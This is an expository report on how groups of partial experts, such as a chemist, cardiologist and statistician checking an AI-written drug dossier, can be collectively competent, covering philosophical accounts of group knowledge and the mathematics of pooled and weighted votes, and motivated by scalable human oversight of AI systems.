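# When a Group of Partial Experts Is Collectively Competent

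## What partial experts and collective competence are

A partial expert is a person whose judgment is reliable on only part of a question. Most specialists are partial experts about most large questions. A cardiologist can say a great deal about a patient's heart but may know little about why the same patient's kidneys are failing. Collective competence is a group's stable ability to answer a range of questions correctly because of how its members work together, rather than by luck. Hospitals, courts and research collaborations regularly face questions that no single member could answer, so they depend on making competent groups out of partial experts. Philosophers of knowledge have studied why they sometimes fail, as have psychologists who run experiments on small groups, researchers who follow medical teams through their working day and, more recently, people who work on the oversight of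 artificial intelligence (AI).

### Specialism and limited view

Definitions of an expert usually start from what the person knows. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 definition requires a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions there. Uygun Tunç quotes and criticises this definition in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*. Goldman's 2016 definition instead requires that an expert be able to help other people solve problems in the domain that they could not solve alone. Both definitions tie expertise to a domain, but many questions span several. According to Uygun Tunç, science today is ordinarily done by collaborating specialists who each understand only part of the phenomenon under study and only part of the tools and methods used to study it.

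Knowledge is also a weak basis for relying on someone. Diederik Stapel, a much-honoured social psychologist, designed sound experiments and then made up the data; the discovery in 2011 led to the retraction of 59 papers. Uygun Tunç points out that Stapel was an outstanding expert by Goldman's earlier definition, yet his results made it harder for other people to find the truth. Uygun Tunç would count as experts only those who speak competently, honestly and completely when others consult them. The definition of a partial expert is based on reliable judgment for much the same reason. Completeness matters because a specialist who gives the right verdict but leaves out a known doubt can badly mislead colleagues who cannot spot the omission.

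A person can be a partial expert because they specialise. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that people specialise more narrowly as problems get harder, and that they can make precise judgments only within their own specialty. For example, a cardiologist may be confident that an illness affecting several organs is not a cardiovascular disease, but have no idea what it is.

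Having a limited view of an argument is different from lacking the expertise to judge it. If a good logician sees only one step from the middle of a two-hundred-step argument, along with the lines just above it, she can say whether the step follows from those lines, but not whether the lines are true or whether the step affects the conclusion. With the whole argument and a free month, she might judge all of it well, so her training is not the problem. More time and more pages would do very little for a cardiologist reading organic chemistry, who needs a chemist's help.

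### The drug report

In this report's recurring example, an AI system has written several hundred pages on a new drug and concluded that the drug may enter human trials. Three people check its work. A chemist can judge whether the manufacturing process yields the compound described, how pure the product is and how well it keeps. A cardiologist can judge whether the animal results suggest a danger to the heart, such as a disturbed rhythm. A statistician can judge the calculations behind the proposed starting dose and whether the planned trial has enough participants to detect harm. None of the three can judge all of it. (A real dossier would also need toxicologists, pharmacologists and others, but three people are enough to show how the parts can fit together or fail to.) Each checker is a partial expert through specialism, and probably also through limited view, since the cardiologist, for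 example, may get only forty pages and an afternoon to read them.

Their shared task is the overall question that every contribution has to help answer, in this case whether the drug may enter human trials. A sub-task is a part of the shared task that falls to one member or a few. For example, one sub-task for the cardiologist is to determine whether the drug disturbs the heart's rhythm at the proposed dose.

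People can each do their own sub-task well and still fail at the shared task. Hospital staff described something close to this in *Front-line decision-making*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions. Services are organized around single organs and guidelines cover single diseases. One participant called the resulting decisions "piecemeal", with each specialist looking after their own area and nobody considering the patient as a whole. Staff saw better coordinated care where general, geriatric and frailty teams took part. These findings are staff impressions, not measurements of how patients fared.

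The question matters now for AI oversight, the work of checking that what AI systems produce is correct and safe, because specialism and limited view both become bigger problems as the systems improve. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that human supervision scales badly when an AI agent works too fast for people to check, or on subjects the reviewer does not know. Speed limits how much of the work a reviewer sees, while unfamiliar subject matter is a problem even for a reviewer with plenty of time. Yin and colleagues expect future systems to take on problems whose solutions are too technical, or cross too many disciplines, for any one person to verify fully. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns handing AI safety research over to AI agents, adds that such research could draw on much larger bodies of evidence, with hard-to-spot correlations between results,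 and on arguments that humans cannot follow. These claims rest on reasoning about what is likely rather than on counts of errors that reviewers have missed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) outlines one proposed remedy, which is to break a top-level task into several smaller ones. In task-decomposed oversight, people divide the work of judging an AI output in this way, often with AI help, so that each person judges a piece they can manage.

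### What counts as collective competence

Competent people do not automatically make a competent group. In *Collective Competence*, a talk based on about fifteen years of studying healthcare teams, Lingard describes Joe, a 75-year-old with diabetes, mild kidney trouble and a history of four heart attacks. While he is in hospital with pneumonia, one of his blood pressure pills makes his kidneys worse, so the doctors stop it. At home he starts taking it again because he does not know he should not. His family doctor, who has not received the discharge note, is worried by old blood sugar results and refers him to a diabetes specialist. The specialist concludes that his current medicine is too weak and prescribes a new one, which is hard on the kidneys. Meanwhile, the home-care nurses have noticed that Joe forgets some doses and doubles others, but they record this in the home-care binder, which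 neither doctor sees. A pharmacy that Joe does not normally use fills the new prescription, and a couple of days later he is in the emergency room with low blood sugar.

Lingard says each clinician did the right thing within their own scope and on the information at hand, but the care as a whole was not competent. Specialism was only part of the problem. The diabetes specialist also lacked information, and would not have prescribed the new drug had he known about Joe's kidneys. Joe's story is a teaching example, so it cannot show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a group can fail without any member failing at their own job.

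Lingard defines collective competence as a distributed capacity of a system that no single person holds. Wagner, Dubé and Gomez-Garibello (2020), in *It takes a team*, treat it as a combination of the members' individual abilities and the relationships and collaboration between them. Langlois (2020), in *Collective competence*, describes individual competence as necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" cannot mean that every member must be competent, because Langlois also reports Lingard's finding that a team can remain competent when one of its members is not.

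Lingard denies that collective competence is a stable trait, since it changes with the situation, and *Beyond Individualism and Independence* likewise describes it as contextual and relational. The definition given earlier calls competence stable only in the sense that the group keeps getting answers right on questions of a given kind, under a given way of working. If either changes, the group may well lose its competence. Langlois makes the same point about teams that cope with one scenario and not with another.

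The definition has to include some kind of stability, because a single correct answer is weak evidence of competence. If nine in ten of the drugs that come before the three checkers are safe, and the checkers approve every drug, they will be right 90% of the time but have no ability to catch the unsafe ones. The questions used to test a group must therefore include some on which the easy answer is wrong.

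Luck can also produce a good result when nobody was trying for it. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, discusses walkers who cut across a university lawn. They wear down the grass, later walkers prefer the worn ground, and the paths can come close to the shortest network linking the buildings. Some theorists treat this as a group solving a problem. Ludwig disagrees: none of the walkers had taken up the problem, so none of them solved it, any more than a man who trips over buried treasure has worked out how to pay his mortgage. (Whether a competent group has a competence of its own, as the philosopher Pino Sánchez holds, or only members who each contribute, is a further dispute that the definition leaves open.)

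A group can also get its answers right because it relies on one strong member. To separate these cases, psychologists compare the group's performance with that of its members. *Collective intelligence in teams* defines weak synergy as doing better than the team's average member and strong synergy as doing better than its best. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in an experiment with 1,231 participants and 20 laboratory tasks, each at three levels of complexity. People worked alone, in threes or in sixes. The researchers compared each group with a set of the same number of people who had done the task alone, so that the only difference was the chance to interact. Groups did better than a randomly chosen member of the comparison set in 19 of the 20 tasks. They did better than its best member in only 5 tasks, and in 26% of the 120 combinations of task, complexity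 and group size. Compared with that best member, groups ranged from three times worse to 60% better.

So a successful group often does no better than its ablest member would have done alone. This finding applies only partly to partial experts. The tasks included typing, building words and assigning students to rooms, each of which one able person can do from start to finish. Nobody can check the whole drug report alone. Even the best single judge has to guess on two-thirds of it, so doing better than the best member is an easy standard to meet. The three checkers should meet it, but they could still be wrong far too often to trust.

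Agreement can also be mistaken for collective competence. Three signatures on the drug report might mean that three people checked it carefully, or that one did and the other two trusted that check. The same problem can arise when AI systems check other AI systems. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the case of two language models that agree a response is "balanced" when a specialist in the subject would say it is not. In its experiments, a leading model that had not been calibrated to experts matched expert consensus far less well on every measure than a calibrated system did, and rewriting the model's instructions did not close the gap. These experiments also used agreement as their standard, but it was agreement among experts, which carries weight because of what those experts can do separately.

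### Three ways to combine work

Groups can combine their members' work in several ways, and what a group needs from its members depends on which way it uses. Ludwig sets out a classic list of these ways by the psychologist Ivan Steiner, three of which matter for partial experts.

In pooling, everyone judges the same question and a rule combines their judgments into one, for example by majority vote or by averaging several stockbrokers' forecasts. Individual errors tend to cancel, so the pooled answer should be more accurate than most members' own answers. If the three checkers pool, each votes on whether the drug may enter trials, and the chemist has one vote out of three even on a point of chemistry.

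In picking the best, members work separately and the group adopts one person's answer, as a design firm might choose which of its staff's entries to send to a competition. The group can then do as well as its best member, but according to *Task performance*, a set of university lecture notes on Steiner, it has to recognise who that is. The drug report has a more basic problem, because none of the three answers to the whole question is likely to be much good.

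When a group divides a task, each member does a different part. Orchestras, research teams and most organisations work this way, and it is the natural choice for the drug report. Dividing lets a group answer a question that no member could answer alone. It also makes the group depend heavily on its weakest contribution, because nobody else may be checking the part where a member makes a bad judgment, whereas in a vote the other members can outvote it.

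Suppose the chemist and the cardiologist each get their sub-task right 95% of the time and the statistician 70%, and the final answer is sound only if all three are right. The chance of a sound answer cannot exceed 70%, however good the other two are. If their mistakes are independent, it is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 63%. Making both the chemist and the cardiologist perfect would raise it to 70%, while improving the statistician to 95% would raise it to about 86%.

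The sum assumes that every part is essential and that nobody covers for anyone else. *The Teamwork Model* describes healthcare teams as so interconnected that a weakness in one part affects the other parts and the whole, which would make matters worse than the sum suggests. Overlapping skills have the opposite effect. Langlois describes a Canadian arthritis clinic that trains all its staff, whatever their profession, to assess inflamed joints in the same way, so that their reports largely agree while each keeps their own specialty. People with this much shared training are more likely to notice a colleague's mistake. The lecture notes on Steiner mention another remedy, matching people to the parts they can do, since a poor statistician may be a good chemist.

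### The candidate conditions

Researchers have proposed lists of what a competent group needs. Langlois summarises one by Nicholas Boreham, who names three elements: making collective sense of events at work, building and using a common base of knowledge, and developing a sense of depending on one another. That suits a hospital team whose members see each other every day. People who check an AI system's report may never meet, so the candidates need a plainer statement:

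1. The members are all working on the same overall question, and they know what it is.
2. Someone has split that question into parts, and each part has gone to a person who can do it reliably.
3. What each member finds out reaches whoever needs it, which takes some knowledge of who knows what, and a person or a procedure puts the pieces back together into one answer.
4. The group learns when it has gone wrong, or has some workable substitute for learning it, and changes how it works as a result.

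## When a competence belongs to the group and not only to its members

Philosophers have made their own lists of what a group needs, usually by asking when a group knows something and which abilities it used to find it out. Collective competence requires more than knowing one answer, because it covers a range of questions. But a group that cannot turn its members' findings into knowledge even once is unlikely to do so regularly, so these lists are a useful check on the four candidate conditions.

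Suppose the chemist, the cardiologist and the statistician have each written a correct report on their sub-task, and together the reports imply that the drug may enter human trials. The reports are in one folder, but nobody reads them together. Does the group know that the drug may enter trials? The folder contains all the information needed to decide whether it may, but none of the three checkers could say.

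### What the members know and what the group knows

The philosopher Frederick Schmitt devised a court case that counts against the simplest view of group knowledge, that a group knows whatever its members know. Pino (2021), in *Group (epistemic) competence*, retells a version in which seven jurors see a police report and hear a witness that both suggest the defendant is guilty. The judge tells them to ignore both, because the report does not put guilt beyond reasonable doubt and the witness is not reliable enough. Although every juror privately thinks the defendant is guilty, the jury acquits.

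Habgood-Coote's version of the jury case, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, avoids the objection that jurors who rely on a doubtful witness do not know anything either. In this version, every juror knows that the accused is guilty, but the rules bar the jury from using hearsay. According to Habgood-Coote, the jury still does not know that the accused is guilty, because its rules stop it from acting on what the jurors know. LSE's *Who Knows?* explains that such rules govern the court and need not apply to any juror as a private person, so a group can lack knowledge that all its members have.

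The jury can still be competent. Courts presumably exclude hearsay because it misleads juries often enough to matter. If so, the rule that keeps this jury ignorant makes juries more reliable over many trials. A group can be right more often by following a rule that sometimes keeps it from an answer it could have had.

Groups can also know things that no member knows. Habgood-Coote takes an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, in which NASA divides the work of building a space shuttle among a programmer, a fuel chemist, an aeronautical engineer and other specialists. None of them knows anything about the others' sub-tasks, but together they build the shuttle. Jenkins and colleagues gave a case like this to 116 people and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 6.48 that the group knows how to do the job, 3.10 that some member does,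 and 1.68 that each member does. The survey is good evidence of how people talk about groups, but poor evidence of what makes a group competent. In Bird's story, at least, the shuttle works, so anyone who hears it already knows that the team was competent.

### Whether the group's skill is anything more than its members' skills

In *Group Virtue Epistemology*, Kallestrup (2016) accepts that a group such as NASA can know something that none of its staff know, but rejects the natural conclusion that NASA also has a skill that none of them have.

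He starts from Ernest Sosa's theory of individual knowledge, in which a belief is knowledge when it is true *because* the believer formed it competently. A belief can be true and competently formed without meeting this condition. For example, a person with good eyesight sees a rock that looks just like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the rock. The belief is true, but not because of the person's eyesight, so the person does not know that there is a sheep.

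Sosa holds that a complete competence requires three components, which Kallestrup illustrates with driving. The *seat* is the basic skill, which a good driver keeps even when asleep or drunk. The *shape* is the driver's present condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. The *situation* is the surroundings, such as a reliable car and a dry road.

For the three checkers, the seat is the chemist's skill in chemistry, the cardiologist's in cardiology and the statistician's in statistics. The situation includes whether they have the full data. According to Pino, Kallestrup counts a group's rules and procedures as part of its shape or situation, not its seat. He can therefore say that a group's competences are nothing over and above its members' combined competences, even though its knowledge can differ from theirs. He grants that a group may be able to do things that no member can do alone,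 but he attributes this to the members' skills and the way the group arranges them, and denies that joining people together creates new skills.

Pino finds it odd that the knowledge should belong to the group while the competence that produced it belongs only to the members. The reply rests on the discursive dilemma, a puzzle that Christian List and Philip Pettit describe. In a version that uses the drug instead of Pino's abstract example, three reviewers each judge whether the compound is pure enough and whether the dose is safe, and the trial may go ahead only if both are true. Reviewer A says yes to both, B accepts only the purity, and C accepts only the dose. Two of the three accept the purity and two accept the dose, but only A thinks the trial may go ahead.

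Pino sees three steps here. First, each reviewer forms a view on purity and on dose. The group then adopts the majority view on each question, and up to this point it depends entirely on its members. Finally, the group reasons from its own two answers as any single reviewer would, concluding that the trial may go ahead because the purity and the dose are both fine. Two of the three members disagree with this conclusion, so Pino credits the competence used in the last step to the group itself.

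Kallestrup can answer that the rule for drawing the conclusion is part of how the group is organised, so it belongs to the shape and not to the seat. Pino replies that Sosa's idea of a seat favours individuals from the start, since Sosa places it in a person's brain, nervous system and body. Pino prefers David Löwenstein's account, on which having a skill means letting the standards of an activity guide what one does, while understanding how they lead to success. On this account, someone who can run, kick and recite the rules of football is not yet a footballer. Standards can guide a group in this sense even though its members have separate brains.

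Kallestrup and Pino disagree largely about how to classify the rule for combining the reviewers' answers. Both think the reviewers need the right skills and a sound rule, so anyone who sets up such a group has to provide both. Pino is right that a list of the members' skills leaves something out. With the same three reviewers and the same opinions, the group says no if it votes on the conclusion and yes if it votes on the parts. Kallestrup can accept this, because his account includes how the members are arranged. However, Pino's argument mainly shows that the group is consistent, but a competence has to make true answers likely. If the majorities on both parts are mistaken, the group can reason faultlessly to a false conclusion.

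In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (2022), Kallestrup argues that some but not all group knowledge goes beyond what the members know.

### Holding parts of an answer

Habgood-Coote uses tools from linguistics to explain how partial experts' pieces of an answer add up. On this account, a question is the set of its possible complete answers. If only Ann and Ben might have come to a party, "Who came?" has four complete answers: both, only Ann, only Ben, or neither. A partial answer rules out some of these. "If Ann came, Ben came too" rules out *only Ann*. "Ann came" rules out *only Ben* and *neither*. Someone who knows just one of these facts cannot say who came, but together the facts leave only the possibility that both did.

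"May the drug enter human trials?" is harder to split, because it has only two possible answers and ruling out one of them settles the matter. Habgood-Coote deals with yes-or-no questions through a case about scouts who want to know whether a bike path is free of litter. Each scout searches one stretch. The state of one clean stretch does not settle the question, but it does so in combination with information that the group can get about the other stretches. This makes "Is my stretch clean?" a subquestion of "Is the path clean?" in a looser sense. The three checkers are in the same position. The cardiologist's finding that the heart is safe says little about the trial by itself, but it counts for a lot next to sound chemistry and a sound starting dose. (A bad finding is different, since a scout who finds one crisp packet has answered the question for everybody.)

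Habgood-Coote then gives four conditions for a group to know the answer to a question:

1. Some members know partial answers to it, or answers to its subquestions.
2. Put together, what they know yields a complete answer.
3. The complete answer is available to the group, meaning that the group is disposed to act on it in the tasks that matter for a group of that kind.
4. The answer is available *because* of what the members know.

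Without the third condition, groups would count as knowing too much. If one NASA employee knows that her keys are in the fridge, NASA would know it too. The condition also explains why it matters which member knows what. Habgood-Coote describes a string quartet that is learning a Mozart piece by heart. The viola player and the cellist know their parts, but the first violinist has learnt both violin parts and the second violinist has learnt nothing. Between them the players know every part and how the parts fit together, but they cannot perform the piece, because the two violin parts are too hard for one person to play at once. They could still record it, with the first violinist recording each violin part separately. Similarly, Lingard's patient Joe was harmed because the doctor who wrote the prescription never learnt what the home-care nurses knew.

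The fourth condition rules out lucky guesses. If a member guesses the right answer and announces it on the group's behalf, the announcement is improper even when the other members hold all the pieces of that answer, because the guess does not draw on those pieces.

*Collective Practical Knowledge Is a Fragmented Interrogative Capacity* treats questions about how the pieces fit together as part of the shared question. This is Habgood-Coote's reply to the worry that conditions like these leave out fit. Knowing how to bake a cake includes knowing the order of the steps, and knowing how to build a shuttle includes knowing which fuselage suits which fuel. For the drug report, one such question is whether the animals in the heart study received the compound at the purity the factory will achieve. If no member can answer it and no procedure settles it, the group lacks a complete answer even though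 its three reports are correct.

A group's knowledge depends on what its members know, so it can vanish when they leave. Habgood-Coote gives the example of the British computing industry, which lost its female workers' know-how in the 1960s when it replaced a largely female workforce with male managers. A group can also gain knowledge without anyone learning anything new, for instance when it admits women to its decision-making committees and so acts on what they already know.

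Jennifer Lackey has raised the main published objection to crediting groups with knowledge that no member has. She argues that a group can act only through its members, and in these cases no member is in a good position to act as if the answer were true. Before the scouts compare notes, a scout who claimed the council's reward for a clean path would be relying on the results from only one stretch. Lackey would say that the scouts are merely in a position to know. Habgood-Coote replies that a member acts properly when drawing on the knowledge spread across the group, and improperly when guessing. That seems right for a spokesperson who has collected everyone's results, but it gives less support to the claim that the scouts knew before anyone had collected them.

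The word "available" raises a further difficulty. Habgood-Coote defines it by what a group would do in normal surroundings when working in accordance with its constitution, meaning its own rules. This definition gives the correct result in the jury case. But suppose that a hospital's rules require a discharge note to reach the family doctor, and that in practice half the notes get lost. A hospital that followed its rules would act on the information, so by this definition the hospital seems to have knowledge that it regularly fails to use. A judgment of its competence should depend on how often the notes arrive.

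### What a group that talks things over must do well

A group that deliberates must do more than pass on findings correctly. In *Group-deliberative competences and group knowledge*, Broncano-Berrocal and Barba (2022) ask which abilities a group must use for a belief it reaches through discussion to count as knowledge. They take no side on whether these abilities reduce to the members' own. They hold that the belief must be true and supported by good, relevant evidence, and that the group must competently base the belief on that evidence.

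They describe a team of medical researchers who investigate a vaccine's safety and do everything well, and they derive seven abilities from the description. To test whether an ability is necessary for knowing the answer, they imagine that the group lacks it but gets the same benefit through luck or outside help. If the group would still know the answer, the ability is not necessary. For example, students who are hopeless at finding literature can still work out what a philosopher meant if their professor gives them the right texts, so skill at gathering evidence is not always necessary.

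| What the group must be good at | Needed to know one answer at one time? |
|---|---|
| Gathering enough good, relevant evidence | Only if there is evidence it ought to have |
| Judging what each member's own evidence supports | Always |
| Keeping bad and irrelevant evidence out of the discussion | No |
| Sharing the good evidence that members hold | No |
| Judging what the shared evidence supports | Always |
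| Keeping money, loyalties and similar influences from shaping the answer | Always |
| Seeking out and weighing evidence against the views discussed | Only if there is such evidence it ought to consider |

The two conditional entries cover cases like that of a medical team that makes the right diagnosis from good evidence but has overlooked a widely known study that should have made it hesitate. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba deny that the team knows the diagnosis.

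The table covers single answers. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba separately ask what a group needs to learn many things in a field over time. For that, the abilities marked "No" become crucial, because no professor will always be there to supply good evidence and remove bad evidence. Collective competence concerns many questions, so the checkers should aim for all the abilities on the list.

One of the "Always" entries looks doubtful given Broncano-Berrocal and Barba's own examples. They allow that a group can know something when an outsider has supplied all the evidence for its discussion, and then the members have no evidence of their own to judge. The requirement that the group judge its *shared* evidence well is much harder to drop, and partial experts have the most trouble meeting it. In the vaccine example, every scientist gathers evidence on the whole hypothesis, understands everyone else's,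 and ends up personally convinced. The cardiologist cannot understand the chemist's purity data in that way. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba do accept that a group may have few skilled judges, and that members who cannot assess a technical paper might agree to rely on a trusted review of the research. The checkers would need a similar arrangement, in which the cardiologist accepts the chemist's verdict on purity and asks only what it means for the heart. This is a weaker ability than the one in the vaccine example, and it works only to the extent that the cardiologist has good grounds to trust the chemist.

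### Whether the members must respond to one another

Nothing so far requires the chemist and the cardiologist to adjust their work to each other during the task. In *Group know-how*, Palermos and Tollefsen (2018) argue that such adjustment, here called mutual feedback, is what makes some kinds of skill belong to the group. Their examples include sports teams, jazz improvisation and dancing the tango.

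As Habgood-Coote reconstructs their argument, they take know-how to be an ability to act responsibly, by regulating what one does according to the standards of the activity. They reject the simpler view that a group's know-how is the sum of what its members know how to do, because any change of membership would then change it, and because the sum would leave out how the members interact. They also reject the view that it consists in the members' agreeing on a way to do the task and intending to follow it. Pino reports their reply that groups often perform skilfully without having agreed on a way beforehand, as when jazz players improvise without an agreed sequence of notes, and that the commitment can develop from the coordination.

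What remains is the interaction itself, and here Palermos and Tollefsen rely on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A small model shows the idea. Let c(t) stand for the state of the chemist's work at time t, and k(t) for the state of the cardiologist's. If the chemist works alone and the cardiologist merely reads the results, then

c(t+1) = f(c(t)) and k(t+1) = g(k(t), c(t)).

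One can work out everything the chemist will do without mentioning the cardiologist, and then work out the cardiologist's course from that. Now let the chemist respond as well:

c(t+1) = f(c(t), k(t)) and k(t+1) = g(k(t), c(t)).

Neither course can now come first, because two steps on, the chemist's work depends on the cardiologist's work, k(t+1), which depends on the chemist's own earlier work, c(t). The chemist might report a trace impurity, and the cardiologist might ask whether it resembles a compound known to disturb the heart's rhythm. That question might lead the chemist to run a finer test, and the result might lead the cardiologist to reread certain heart tracings. If these effects simply added up, one could still say how much of the outcome was due to each person. When they combine in more complicated ways, as Palermos and Tollefsen suppose, there is no such division. They conclude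 that the performance belongs to the group, as a single system whose members restrict one another's actions and so reliably achieve what they would achieve only by luck, if at all, on their own.

The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than this. The functions f and g still describe how two individual people respond, and someone who knew both functions and the starting point could calculate the rest. So the loop shows that nobody can measure the chemist's contribution by watching the chemist alone. It does not show that the group's skill is anything beyond its members and their connections, and Kallestrup could accept every line of the model. Nor does a loop make a group accurate, since two people can talk each other into a mistake by the same mechanism. (Whether feedback does improve accuracy is a matter for experiments.)

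Habgood-Coote objects that Palermos and Tollefsen's account fits only small, closely interacting groups. NASA can build a shuttle, and a civil service can calculate a nation's income tax, although most of the people involved never deal with each other. *Group Inquiry* adds the Manhattan Project, in which many people helped to enrich uranium without knowing what they were doing or who else was involved. Palermos and Tollefsen could answer that small and large groups have different kinds of know-how. Habgood-Coote prefers a single account because it is simpler and doesn't have to define where small groups end and large ones begin, but concedes that these arguments are not decisive.

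Jonathan Birch's account, which Habgood-Coote also discusses, is similar to theirs but milder. Two people jointly know how to do something, according to Birch, if each can do their own part in a way that helps the other coordinate, and each can predict, monitor and adjust to what the other does. Pianists in a duet, for instance, raise their heads at the start of a phrase to help each other coordinate. By this standard, two people who divide a room with tape and paint half each are only using their separate skills near each other. Three checkers who work in separate offices and post their reports to a folder are like the painters.

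But painters who divide a room this way do get it painted. Habgood-Coote's later account explains how, because it allows for groups that answer their questions about fit either in advance or along the way. A commercial kitchen settles most of these questions beforehand, with a plan and a work station for each cook. Two experienced cooks inventing a menu together settle them as they go. Both kitchens can be competent, but the first kitchen's competence depends on whether the planner foresaw how the dishes would fit together.

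### The folder

If nobody will ever read the three reports together, none of the four accounts gives a reason to say that the group knows the drug may enter trials. For Habgood-Coote, the members know the right things, which together add up to the answer, but that answer is not available to the group. At most, one could say the group has the justification for an answer it does not hold. On Kallestrup's account, the skills are all present, but nothing organises them into a group verdict, so there is no verdict whose truth could be due to those skills. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba require a belief that the group reaches by deliberating, and nobody has deliberated. For Palermos and Tollefsen, whose subject is know-how, three people who never affected each other's work have not shown any know-how as a group.

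The accounts disagree if the case changes slightly. Suppose that every Friday, reliably, a coordinator reads the folder and combines the reports, and the agency acts on the result. On Habgood-Coote's account, the group probably knows the answer already on Wednesday, just as the scouts know the path is clean before they have compared notes. The other accounts give no reason to say so yet. By Friday evening the group has a verdict, and if that verdict is true because of the three checkers' skills, it can meet Kallestrup's conditions as well. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba would still look for a discussion among the members. Palermos and Tollefsen would find no group know-how even then, because nothing the coordinator learned has gone back to the chemist, the cardiologist or the statistician.

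Kallestrup discusses an example of Lackey's which suggests that the group still matters on Friday, even if the coordinator is the one who knows the answer. Morris asks a passer-by for directions and forms a true belief about the way. He ends up knowing the way, but his belief is true mainly because of the passer-by's competence. The coordinator relies on the three checkers in much the same way. A good coordinator can tell a careful report from a careless one and see how the reports bear on each other, but without the checkers there would be no reports to combine.

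The accounts therefore share two requirements. The members who contribute must be reliable about their own parts, and some arrangement must connect those parts to what the group concludes or does, so that the group gets the right answer because of what its members know and not by accident. The jury and the folder both fail the second requirement, the jury because a rule blocks the connection and the folder because nobody has made it.

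Philosophers disagree about how much the members must interact. Palermos and Tollefsen build their account of group know-how on mutual interaction, and Birch requires at least the ability to monitor and adjust. Broncano-Berrocal and Barba require the members to exchange evidence, but not to keep adjusting their work to one another. Kallestrup requires only a suitable arrangement, and Habgood-Coote accepts a plan made in advance. The shuttle and uranium cases are strong evidence that groups can succeed at very hard tasks with little contact between most members, provided that someone has worked out beforehand how the parts fit. Interaction matters more when nobody could have worked that out. If whoever planned the check of the drug report did not foresee that a trace impurity might affect the heart, the chemist and the cardiologist will probably have to talk to each other to find out.

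## Pooling judgments on one shared question

Pooling requires less interaction than any other way of combining work. All the members answer the same question separately and a rule combines their answers into one, so nobody has to understand or adjust to anyone else's part. The classic argument for pooling is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

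The theorem applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions. First, every member has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. Second, the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong does not change the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (leaving aside ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

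The votes then behave like tosses of a coin that favours the truth. The more tosses there are, the closer the share of correct ones tends to be to p, which is more than half. For an odd number n of members, the probability of a correct majority is

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and adding more such members makes it worse.

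Partial experts do not all have the same probability p of being right. Suppose the three checkers vote on whether the drug is pure enough, and the chemist is right 90% of the time while the other two are guessing. The majority is right if the chemist is right and at least one colleague agrees (0.9 × 0.75), or if the chemist is wrong and both colleagues guess correctly (0.1 × 0.25). That comes to 70%, compared with 90% for asking the chemist alone. With ten guessers instead of two, the majority is right about 60% of the time, and with a hundred, about 53%.

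Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups can still hold when members differ in reliability. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) reviews proofs that the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows, if the members' average reliability stays fixed above one half. This is of little help to a small group. The chemist and ten guessers have an average reliability of 54%, and their majority vote does about as well as it would if the chemist's skill were spread evenly, making each of the eleven right 54% of the time.

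Arrhenius and Markström also warn against reading these proofs as an argument for variety. For a given average reliability above one half, a group with unequal members does at least as well as one with equal members. Three people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. Three people with reliabilities of 100%, 100% and 10% have the same average, and their majority is always right. The second group does better because two of its members never make a mistake, while the third contributes nothing.

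Extra judges also need time, which matters when members are partial experts because they have seen too little. Suppose each reviewer starts at chance and gains ten percentage points of reliability for every hour spent with the dossier. One reviewer with three hours reaches 80%. Three reviewers with an hour each reach 60%, and their majority is right only 65% of the time. In Arrhenius and Markström's model of this trade-off, the three can be more reliable than the one only if they learn more than twice as fast as someone working alone, for instance because they teach one another.

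### Weighting the votes

The obvious remedy for unequal members is to give the better ones more weight. If errors are independent and both answers are equally likely at the start, the best weight for a member with reliability p is

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

The reason is that a "yes" from this member is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. For independent members these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. (This supposes that members are equally good at recognising both answers and that both kinds of mistake are equally costly.)

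With natural logarithms, a member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the second kind to outvote one of the first. A guesser gets zero. Someone who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the group should count that vote for the opposite answer. In the group of the chemist and ten guessers, only the chemist's vote now counts, so the group is right 90% of the time, the same as the chemist alone.

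Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, likewise note that when members differ in competence, the best rule is usually not a simple majority. But the right weights depend on knowing each member's p, and bad weights can be much worse than none. Suppose that two specialists are right 90% of the time, and that a third is right 70% of the time but has a reputation for being right 99% of the time. Based on that reputation, the third gets a weight of 4.60, more than the other two combined, and so alone determines the group's answer. The group is then right 70% of the time, whereas a simple majority of the same three would be right 94% of the time.

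A partial expert's p also depends on the question, so the weights have to change with it. The chemist deserves a weight of 2.20 on purity and perhaps zero on heart rhythm. Somebody therefore has to find out who is reliable about what.

Votes are informative, too, only if members report what they think, and even members who want nothing but the right answer may have a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, in which case four competent people think the defendant innocent, so she should vote to acquit. If all nine reason like this, they acquit a defendant whom every one of them believes to be guilty. (The reasoning undermines itself, since it assumes that the other eight vote sincerely.)

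### Judges who make the same mistakes

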